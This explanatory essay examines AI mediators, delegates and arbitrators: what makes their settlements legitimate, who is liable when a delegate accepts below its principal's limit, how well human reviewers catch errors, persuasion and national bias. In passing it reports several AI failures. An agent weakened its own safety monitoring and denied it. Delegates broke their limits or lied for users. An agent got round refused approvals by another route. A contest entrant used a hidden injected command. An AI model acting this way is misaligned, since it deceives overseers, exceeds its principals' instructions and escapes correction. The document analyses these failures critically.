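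Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, against an average of 3.95, and lowered the expected quality of the discussion by 0.29. These effects were small but uneven. By the study's estimates, someone who rated the risks of AI two points below average would be almost as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, while someone two points above average would be 0.56 points less willing. People were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which researchers consider its most promising use, and much less wary of using it to check facts.

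The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, liked the AI's statements. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that trying such a system may make people more supportive of it, but people have to decide whether to take part before then. If those who distrust AI don't take part, the statement will leave out their views on housing or schools as well as on AI.

In a survey by the American Arbitration Association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not (*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, 2026). Experience may explain the difference, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The respondents work in arbitration, so the survey doesn't show whether people who lose a case would trust AI too.

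### Why acceptance does not prove legitimacy

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' result helps anyone selling a system with human review, but it undermines the use of public approval as evidence. If people are equally satisfied whether the reviewer studies the file or glances at it, their satisfaction can't show that the review is any good. The researchers call this danger "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

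Explanations can mislead in the same way. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked made people trust unfavourable rulings more and plan fewer appeals. That is welcome when the rulings are right, but it can keep wrong ones from being corrected. A better aim for an explanation is to improve the decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2026 study, had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with explanations based on definitions of fairness, and judged the explanations by how fair the decisions were. As the title indicates, the explanations helped, though the sample was small.

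Perceptions of fairness still matter, because a ceasefire that one side regards as rigged probably won't last. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. But to know whether a settlement deserves acceptance, researchers also have to follow what happens to the parties, and they have hardly begun to do this. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

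### Four conditions for legitimacy

Anyone offered an AI settlement can check it against four conditions that draw on both sides of the argument:

- Free consent: the parties knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused without losing much.
- A hearing: they could put their side to the decision-maker, and a good argument could have changed the result.
- Intelligible reasons: the explanation is specific enough for them to find a mistake in it.
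- A way to appeal or leave: they can take the matter to a different decision-maker or walk away.

Accuracy is not on the list because a losing party usually can't measure it, though hearings, reasons and appeals help expose mistakes. The conditions can also partly substitute for one another. For example, someone who can easily reject a bad proposal doesn't need much explanation of it.

| System | Free consent | Hearing | Intelligible reasons | Appeal or exit |
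|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | Usually | Yes | Needed if it predicts what a court would do | Yes, if the party has an alternative |
| Group statement | Participants only | Participants only | Weak | Yes, until officials act on it |
| AI delegate | Yes, from the principal | Only on what it asked about | Only the delegate's own account | Until it commits |
| AI arbitrator | If it is informed and voluntary | Mostly in writing | Often brief | Very little |
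| Crisis agent | Only through laws made in advance | No | Afterwards, if at all | No |

People have the most reason to accept a settlement from an AI when it acts as a mediator, because they can reject what it proposes. That protection is weaker for a parent in a custody dispute who can't afford a lawyer and has no other source of help. If the mediator tells her that a court would probably give her only alternate weekends with her children, she may accept its proposal as though it were a ruling. She should be able to see which cases the prediction is based on and show them to someone else.

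People who help write a group statement can criticise it and vote against it. If a council treats the statement as the town's decision, their neighbours have little reason to accept it, because they could do neither. Even the participants have only some of the reasons to accept it, since a model chooses which drafts they see by predicting how they would vote. Some critics also reject consensus as a goal. In their view, someone can consent to take part without consenting to appear in agreement.

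An AI delegate's main weakness is that its principal may not be heard. If the delegate writes an opinion on a new subject from old notes, the principal has not been heard on that subject, even if they agreed to the arrangement. The principal also cannot withdraw once the delegate commits. A cancellation period of, say, two days would let them withdraw, but would leave the other side uncertain until it ended.

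Parties to an arbitration want a final answer, so an AI arbitrator leaves them almost no way out. Consent, the hearing and the reasons given for the award therefore matter more. Consent to a human arbitrator doesn't cover a machine, as the Quebec court's annulment of an AI-reasoned award illustrates. Parties could also agree in advance on an appeal to a human, though this would use up some of the time they had saved. Running the same model again would be a poor appeal because it would probably repeat the mistake.

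A crisis agent that opens floodgates doesn't give the people downstream a hearing or a way out, and any reasons it gives come too late. However, a human commander with ten minutes to decide can't hear them either. The commander's authority comes from a public office and from laws that people could debate beforehand. A legislature could authorise software on the same basis to stop trains when sensors detect an earthquake, because everyone can know in advance what it will do and a stopped train can start again. An agent that will weigh a city against a village in a way nobody can predict is much harder to authorise, because citizens have no rule to debate beforehand.

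### Consent in the small print

In the refund story from the robot court experiments, John pays an online shop $2,500 for a camera. The purchase terms require arbitration for all disputes, so he must use it when the shop refuses a refund. A company could provide for an AI arbitrator by adding one sentence to such terms, and few customers would notice.

Companies can defend these clauses by pointing out that nobody has time to negotiate the terms of every purchase, and that cheap dispute resolution may keep prices down. If a $30 parcel goes missing, most buyers would probably choose a free decision within the hour. This argument is decent for small purchases but much weaker for a job or a home, where people have more to lose and often less choice about whether to sign. It also assumes that the company chose a fair system, but the company will see thousands of disputes and can learn which system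 suits it, while John will probably have only one.

The refund dispute was also the story that participants found least fair. When a human arbitrator refused John the refund, they rated the procedure about 3.6 out of 7. In another story, they gave about 4.2 to an algorithm that kept John in jail before trial. Perhaps they disliked the compulsory arbitration, or perhaps they thought John deserved his money. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that people may consider a process unfair even when a human makes the decision.

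A company can make consent more meaningful by asking for it again once there is a dispute, as the American Arbitration Association does for its AI tool. By then the customer knows what is at stake. But consent means little if the only alternative is a lawsuit that costs more than the camera. Access to a small-claims court would make the customer's consent more meaningful and give the company a reason to offer a better system.

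### People who never agreed

The parties to a settlement cannot consent on behalf of people who had no part in it. Suppose three villages draw 100 units of water a day from a river, 30 each for the two upstream and 40 for the one downstream. The upstream villages quarrel, and an AI mediator proposes that each take 40, which they both like. Their leaders get a full hearing, are free to walk away, and sign willingly. The downstream village, which had no part in the talks, is left with 20 units, half of what it had before.

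This deal meets all four conditions for the two villages that signed it and none for the third. The mediator should therefore find out who else depends on the river before it proposes anything, and those people need a chance to object before the deal takes effect. If the third village can't block the deal itself, it needs a court or another authority that can.

Children are in a similar position when their parents divorce. Two parents may agree to a schedule that has a seven-year-old changing homes every other day because it suits their shifts. Courts in many countries can refuse to approve such an agreement if it is bad for the child. An AI mediator could help by asking how far each home is from the school, or by warning that a young child may struggle with so many moves. But this child may have a strong opinion, and a model's estimate of what children that age usually need is no substitute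 for hearing it. Somebody the child trusts should ask, and a judge should be able to reject the schedule even if both parents are satisfied with it.

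## Who answers for a bad settlement

A judge can reject a custody schedule before it harms the child. But many people discover that a settlement is bad only after it has taken effect, and then they want somebody to explain it, fix it or pay for the harm.

Suppose a landlord wants to renovate a flat and offers the tenant money to leave a year early. The tenant subscribes to an AI delegate and tells it to accept no less than $8,000. The two sides use an online mediation service, and when the talks stall, its AI mediator proposes $5,000. The delegate accepts. A clerk at the service sees the names, the address and the sum, and approves the deal a few seconds later. The tenant is now $3,000 worse off, by her own valuation, than with no deal.

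This could easily happen, since some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested sold below their principals' limits. Five parties had a hand in the result:

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Her limit, but not what the delegate was agreeing to | Her instructions and her choice of delegate |
| Delegate's provider | How often its delegates break limits, if it tested them | Whether software blocks offers below the limit |
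| Mediator's operator | Both sides' messages, and perhaps the landlord's limit | What the mediator may propose and what the clerk sees |
| Model developer | How reliably the model follows instructions in general | The model's training |
| Clerk | The names, the address and the sum | The final approval |

### Does the deal bind the tenant?

A tenant whose AI delegate accepts a bad settlement is probably bound by it. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a template that countries can enact, so it binds nobody by itself. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The tenant used the delegate to negotiate, so the acceptance is hers, and it doesn't stop being hers just because she didn't expect it.

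The Model Law covers negotiating and concluding contracts, but UNCITRAL explains in its guide that the law does not cover an entire dispute resolution process. A settlement is a contract, so the law seems to cover the delegate's acceptance even if it does not cover the mediator's work.

The rule is hard on the tenant, but the landlord may have hired builders by now. If people could disown any deal they disliked, nobody would want to negotiate with their delegates.

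Article 8, an optional provision, might let the tenant avoid the settlement. The landlord could not rely on the acceptance if the tenant could not reasonably have expected it and the landlord knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Suppose her delegate had told the landlord earlier that she would take no less than $8,000. That leak would have weakened her position in the talks, but it might help her now, because the landlord should have found a sudden acceptance at $5,000 odd. The landlord could reply that negotiators often bluff about their limits.

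Parties can also agree in advance what happens when a system does something unexpected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute. These terms cover only deals between businesses. The institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

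Even if the settlement binds the tenant to leave the flat for $5,000, someone else may owe her the difference. UNCITRAL treats whose act the settlement was and who is liable for it as separate questions, and its Model Law leaves her free to bring a claim against the AI delegate's provider under other laws.

### What the companies might owe her

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's web page ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

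Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

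The tribunal's reasoning would help the tenant most if a company had told her something false. If the provider had promised on its website that its delegates never go below a limit, she could argue that she relied on that promise. Her claim would be harder to make if the AI mediator had wrongly told her delegate that she had no legal right to stay. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on a false statement, but only software read the one about the tenant's rights. A court could treat the delegate's reliance as hers, just as it treats the acceptance as hers, but *Moffatt* does not settle that.

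The tribunal also did not decide how far a company's terms can protect it, because Air Canada cited its terms but never produced them. Software companies commonly cap what they owe, often at the fees a customer has paid over the past year. If the tenant pays $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of a $3,000 loss under such a cap. Some courts refuse to enforce caps that are unfair to consumers. The model's developer is even harder to hold liable, because the tenant may have no contract with it, although some proposed US rules would put more of the liability on developers.

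The European Union's new product liability directive will not help her either. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But a bad bargain is a purely economic loss, which does not by itself trigger liability, and the test for a defect is whether the product is safe, not whether it does its job well. The tenant would have to use other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

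The directive could matter more in a crisis. Under its preamble, courts should consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. By the same logic, people injured in a flood might have a claim against the maker of an AI adviser that failed to warn of it.

If an arbitrator had awarded the $5,000, the tenant could have asked a court to set the award aside, but probably could not have made the arbitrator pay. The American Arbitration Association states that a human remains responsible for awards its AI tool drafts, yet its rules exclude arbitrators' liability, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) notes. The usual justification is that arbitrators could not decide freely if every losing party could sue them. That is a good reason to protect arbitrators who have weighed the evidence, but it applies less strongly when an arbitrator signs a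 draft without reading it.

The clerk did not decide the dispute, so this reasoning hardly applies to him. But suing him would achieve little, because he probably doesn't have much money and employers generally answer for the mistakes their staff make at work.

### How often do reviewers catch mistakes?

The service can point out that a human approved the deal. Whether this protected the tenant depends largely on what the clerk could see.

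Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that in fact contains the raw invoices. The volunteers used one of four screens:

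| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The clerk had something like the first screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. In the tenant's case, one extra line showing her $8,000 minimum might have been enough.

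Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests, and half the requests they saw were bad. A clerk who sees one bad request in a hundred may well be less alert.

Professionals also miss errors in AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six doctors who worked from AI-drafted notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-written notes unchanged. Some of those may have needed no changes, but individual doctors changed, on average, anywhere from 2% to 69% of the words, so a doctor's review is weak evidence that a note was checked carefully.

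The European Commission ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

Judges seem less easily led. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds no evidence that they rely too much on automated risk scores, and cites a study in which the scores' influence fell over time. But a judge gets a score as one piece of information among many and still has to make the decision, while the clerk is given a finished deal to approve.

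### What makes review work better

Bonuses for accuracy and better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity (2025)*, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their judgements were correct, but their overall accuracy did not rise, with or without AI help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work, which made people more confident in their verdicts but not meaningfully more accurate.

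Asking users for approval too often makes their review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

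A fixed limit such as the tenant's doesn't need a reviewer, because code can block any offer below $8,000. It is harder to get people to choose a firm rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

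People in the group that set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then often approved the actions when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action individually. The tenant might also have chosen "ask me first" and then accepted $5,000 at the end of a long day. A provider could prevent this by blocking any settlement below a figure the user calls a minimum, unless the user deliberately removes the block.

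Liability can also affect how much checking an employer pays for. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to fix it and c the loss from missing it, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of bad drafts is above κ/(c − R).

Suppose the clerk needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 to fix it, and each missed error creates 600 minutes of work for the mediation service. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 5% of settlements are bad, the service saves the most time by having the clerk spend about nine minutes on each one, and errors get through in 0.85% of cases. Now suppose the tenants bear most of the loss, so a missed error creates only 60 minutes of work for the service. The threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, and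 checking would take more of the service's time than it saves. Out of 1,000 settlements with 50 bad ones, the service would then miss all 50, compared with eight or nine in the first case.

The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error, but a clerk who can't see the tenant's instructions might never find it. That may be one reason bonuses don't always work. Liability would probably do the most good by giving the service a reason to improve the clerk's screen.

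Lijo's model also predicts that people who trust an AI too much will work faster and make more mistakes. The only direct test so far used an AI reviewer. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

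### Keeping secrets and keeping records

The tenant needs a record of the talks to prove what went wrong, because the delegate's own account may be false. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The mediator's records would be more reliable, but mediators normally promise secrecy so that people will speak frankly. Many legal systems also keep what the parties said out of later court cases. Suppose the landlord had privately told the mediator he would pay up to $9,000. The tenant would want to know this, because it would show she could have had more than $8,000. If his limit had been $6,000, there should have been no deal, and she would still have her home. But if unhappy parties could routinely obtain such figures, landlords would stop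 disclosing them, and mediators would find fewer good deals.

Zaghouani's idea of tracing each clause to the contributions behind it works well when people have submitted opinions for a public statement. In a mediation, though, honestly explaining why the mediator proposed $5,000 might reveal the other side's limit.

The simplest solution is to keep separate records. The tenant's instructions and her delegate's messages contain few of the landlord's secrets, and they would show that the delegate had an $8,000 limit and accepted $5,000. They wouldn't show whether the mediator had treated her unfairly. To check that, the service could store a sealed copy of the whole exchange with an outside auditor, who would answer only narrow questions, such as whether the mediator had passed on either side's limit. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, and even a yes-or-no answer can reveal something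 confidential.

The provider might also claim that the tenant invented her $8,000 limit afterwards. To guard against this, the delegate could combine her instruction with a long random code at the start, compute a digital fingerprint of the result and give only the fingerprint to the mediation service. Nobody could work out the limit from the fingerprint. If the provider disputed the limit, the tenant would reveal the instruction and the code, and anyone could check that they produced the same fingerprint. This would prove what she had asked for, but it wouldn't explain why the delegate ignored it.

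UNCITRAL's guide says other laws might require people to disclose information such as operation logs and details of malfunctions. It also says the parties may be unable to get this information when another company runs the system and can legally withhold it.

### Can everyone be innocent?

Some people argue that delegation can leave nobody responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Blame usually requires both knowledge and control. The tenant gave a clear order, the provider had never heard of this deal, and the mediator only made a suggestion. The developer had trained a model for general use, and the clerk approved a sum that looked ordinary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to a human who understood and could influence it. None of the people involved in this deal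 clearly meets that condition.

The usual reply is that the law can always assign responsibility to someone, even when no one is to blame. Employers pay for accidents their staff cause, and article 7 of the Model Law makes the tenant responsible for an acceptance she had forbidden. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law. A landlord whose delegate lied for him, as some delegates did for their users in the cheating experiments, could not simply blame the software.

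This reply is convincing about who pays. But accountability also includes explaining a decision and correcting it, and a company can pay $3,000 without finding out what went wrong. The wrong person can also be held liable under a rule. Making the clerk pay would punish someone who could not see the mistake, and would give the companies no reason to fix their systems.

The gap looks smaller when we consider the design of the system instead of this one deal. The provider left the $8,000 limit as an instruction the model could ignore, although ordinary code could have enforced it. The mediation service decided what the clerk would see. Neither knew about this tenant, but both could have known that some delegates would break their limits.

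The best rule for such cases is probably to let an innocent landlord keep the deal and make the provider compensate the tenant, with the mediation service sharing the cost if its screen hid the problem. Providers would pass the cost on to customers, but it need not be large. If one deal in a hundred fell $3,000 short, compensation would add about $30 to the price of each deal.

The case would be harder if the tenant had only asked for "a good deal", because $5,000 might then be a poor result that broke no promise. A client might also get no money back from a human negotiator who followed instructions but did badly.

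Sometimes people are harmed even though nobody made a mistake, as when a crisis agent lawfully floods farms to save a city. The government that authorised the agent could still owe the farmers compensation, and it should set the terms before the flood.

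## How parties, designers and suppliers can tilt the outcome

The tenant in the renovation example lost $3,000 by accident, because a delegate ignored her limit and a clerk didn't notice. But people can also steer a settlement, sometimes without realising it. Parties hide what they want, designers decide which proposals anyone sees, and the companies that train the models influence how those models treat each side.

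### Why parties misstate what they want

A buyer who needs a web address in time for a product launch has reason not to mention the launch, because the seller would raise the price. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from openness, but only the person who opens up risks being exploited. Buyers therefore understate what they would pay, and sellers overstate what they need.

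An AI mediator that both sides trusted with the truth might seem to solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can solve it completely. Their theorem is about a buyer and a seller of a single item who don't know each other's values, when there is a real chance that no price would suit both. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) suggests thinking of the rules for such a sale as a trusted mediator. Ideally, that mediator would meet four conditions:

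- The sale happens whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Neither side can gain by lying to the mediator.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The mediator doesn't need outside money to make the sale work.

The theorem shows that no mediator can meet all four.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by d with probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) over the gaps at which a sale happens. If every worthwhile sale happened, the gap could be anything from 0 to 1, and the average gain would be 1/6. The best mediator that meets the other three conditions completes a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4, which gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. The 44% of worthwhile sales it loses are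 those with the least to gain.

Blind bidding shows how the sales get lost. Suppose a used machine could be worth anything up to $12,000 to either side, and software splits the difference between two secret figures. In one stable pattern of bidding, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the buyer enters two thirds of its value plus $1,000, and the seller enters two thirds of its value plus $3,000. A buyer who values the machine at $9,000 therefore enters $7,000, while a seller who values it at $6,600 enters $7,400. The buyer's figure is lower than the seller's, so there is no sale, although any price between $6,600 and $9,000 would have left both better off.

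A more capable model would not remove this loss, because it comes from what people choose to reveal. A mediator could do better if someone subsidised the deals or forced people to take part. It could also look for evidence that the parties can't fake, such as a public announcement of the buyer's launch date, but few people would want a mediator to search their emails. Many people are more honest than the theorem assumes, so they complete more deals but are easy to exploit.

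The loss can be larger than in the standard example. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best workable rules always secure at least half of the possible gains when the two values are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. But according to *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021), these rules are typically impossible to implement in practice, and often complex and unintuitive even when they can be computed. AI could help compute them, but it would still need to know how likely each value was.

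### Asking again after the deal

Yang and Nyarko tested a partial solution, which is to ask the parties for their secrets once revealing them can no longer hurt them. After the two sides have agreed on a price for the web address, the buyer can mention the launch without paying more. The seller may then admit to wanting a quick sale too.

In one experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. For some of the pairs that reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and drafted a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both sides accepted 87% of the time. People in this group were more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The new drafts rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the pairs had not thought of or had not dared to raise.

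Older software was much worse at helping people improve inefficient deals. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software used preferences that people had entered before negotiating, and they had to reopen the talks themselves.

This method only improves existing deals, so it can't recover sales that never happened. People who expect a second round might also hold back concessions for it, which an experiment with strangers who meet once would not show.

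### Writing for the machine

Parties can also try to influence the model through their wording. A language model takes in evidence, argument and instructions as text, and may not reliably tell them apart. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest, for example, the winner for value claimed used a hidden command. Lawyers have always written with a particular judge in mind, but a trick that works on a popular model could work in every dispute that model handles.

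The simplest protection is to let each side read what the other has submitted. That isn't possible in private interviews, so the operator has to check those accounts. It could use separate software to reduce each side's account to a plain list of claims, then see whether the mediator proposes the same terms from the lists as from the original accounts. If the terms change, the wording probably influenced them.

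### Leaving out the winning proposal

Designers can tilt an outcome without touching the vote. Suppose nine households must agree on how to pay for a new lift. They could pay equal shares, pay more the higher they live, or use a mixture of the two:

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on the lower floors | By floor | Mixture | Equal shares |
| 3 on the top floors | Equal shares | Mixture | By floor |
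| 2 in the middle | Mixture | Equal shares | By floor |

The mixture beats equal shares six votes to three and payment by floor five to four. But if the software offers only the other two proposals, equal shares win five to four. Everyone has voted honestly and the count is correct, yet six of the nine households would have preferred the mixture, which they never saw. The result saves the top floors money, and leaving out the mixture is easy to excuse because the fewest households rank it first.

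No counting rule, including the Schulze method, can choose a proposal that it never receives. The omission may also be accidental. A model that drafts 32 statements could produce 32 versions of two ideas, and members could not tell that a third was missing. Letting members add their own proposals, as Habermolt's delegates can, is an easy remedy, but it works only if they have time to think of any.

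In a two-party negotiation, whoever makes the first proposal can have a similar advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that deals between AI delegates depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how important each issue was to each side. Making the delegates state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient. If a mediation service always has its software propose the company's standard offer first, customers whose delegates bargain like this will probably settle close to that offer.

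### How persuasive AI can be

A mediator also influences people by talking to them. The largest experiments on this are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average version of the AI moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

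In this study, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal information so that it could tailor its arguments to each individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a finished model behaves, also had a large effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

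When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims a model made. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled persuaders. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI wrote 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

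AI's persuasive effects may be smaller in real elections, which are a harder test. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

### Would it work in a private meeting?

The effect should be weaker in mediation, because none of these people were settling a dispute. The models had instructions to win an argument, which a mediator normally doesn't. The participants were paid to take part, and most probably had little at stake in the policies they discussed. A landlord who has dealt with the same tenant for three years knows things that a chatbot can't talk him out of, and he may have a lawyer.

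One experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give up their own money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. A pound is much less than the deposit or year's wages that might be at stake in a dispute, but the result shows that the AI's advantage in persuasion isn't limited to changing opinions.

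Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI, and from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect for the human persuaders. That is reassuring for elections, where people have time to change their minds back, but it doesn't help someone who signed a settlement before the effect faded.

Private meetings also remove a safeguard, since the other side isn't there to object. A mediator that interviews each side alone, as Bergen and Kraus propose, could tell an employee that her claim for unpaid wages is weak and tell her employer that it is strong. Both would be keener to settle, and a company that rewarded its mediator for settlements could end up training it to give such conflicting assessments. Human mediators are sometimes tempted to do the same, but they do it one case at a time. In the 2026 experiments, participants could hardly tell when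 their partner was making false claims, so the employee might never suspect the mediator.

A persuasive AI mediator could favour one side without anyone intending it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 with people who knew more. If this pattern carries over to mediation, a mediator that presses both sides equally hard will sway a first-time tenant more than it sways a landlord with 200 flats.

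An obvious precaution is to keep the mediator's messages short, as Bergen and Kraus do. Judging by the 2026 experiments, this would reduce a mediator's persuasiveness to about that of a skilled human persuader, which can still be high. An auditor could also compare what the mediator told each side about its chances in court. If it told the employee they had a 30% chance of winning and the employer that it had a 30% chance of successfully defending the claim, it misled at least one of them.

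### Which countries do models favour?

When governments are in dispute, a mediator's view of the countries matters as well. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, tested this with records of the United Nations Security Council. They had four models vote as each of the five permanent members on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, then compared the results with the real votes. These are the numbers of votes in favour, averaged over three runs:

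| Country | Real votes | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 49 | 56 | 57 | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 60 | 63 | 58 | 61 |
| France | 40 | 61 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Russia | 32 | 3 | 32 | 9 | 37 |
| China | 33 | 7 | 48 | 29 | 43 |

All four models, including the Chinese model Qwen, greatly overstated the three Western countries' support. GPT-4o-mini predicted that Russia would vote in favour 3 times, when it actually did so 32 times. Two reasoning models predicted the votes better overall, so newer models may be less distorted.

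Part of this is a general tendency towards yes votes. Qwen assigned all five countries too many, though the excess was larger for the Western ones. Being seen favourably may not help a country in mediation, because a mediator that expects France to support nearly everything might ask it for the next concession.

The pattern also depends on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked which of two countries was more irresponsible, the models most often named Russia and the United States. In a follow-up, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) told models that a veto had blocked a resolution that had actually passed, and asked who had cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time. The researchers count such answers as bias, but Russia is a sensible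 guess because it voted against more of the failed drafts than any other permanent member.

Other research finds that models lean against the United States. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models, half American and half Chinese, to help users gain power or take it from others. The models refused less often when the United States would lose power to someone else than when an American user would take it. But they were more willing to help the United States when nobody would lose power. The differences in refusal rates were small, at most 1.7 percentage points between requests that favoured the American side and those that favoured the Chinese side. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may rate a country's record highly and still be more willing to help its weaker rivals.

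### Language, training and a single instruction

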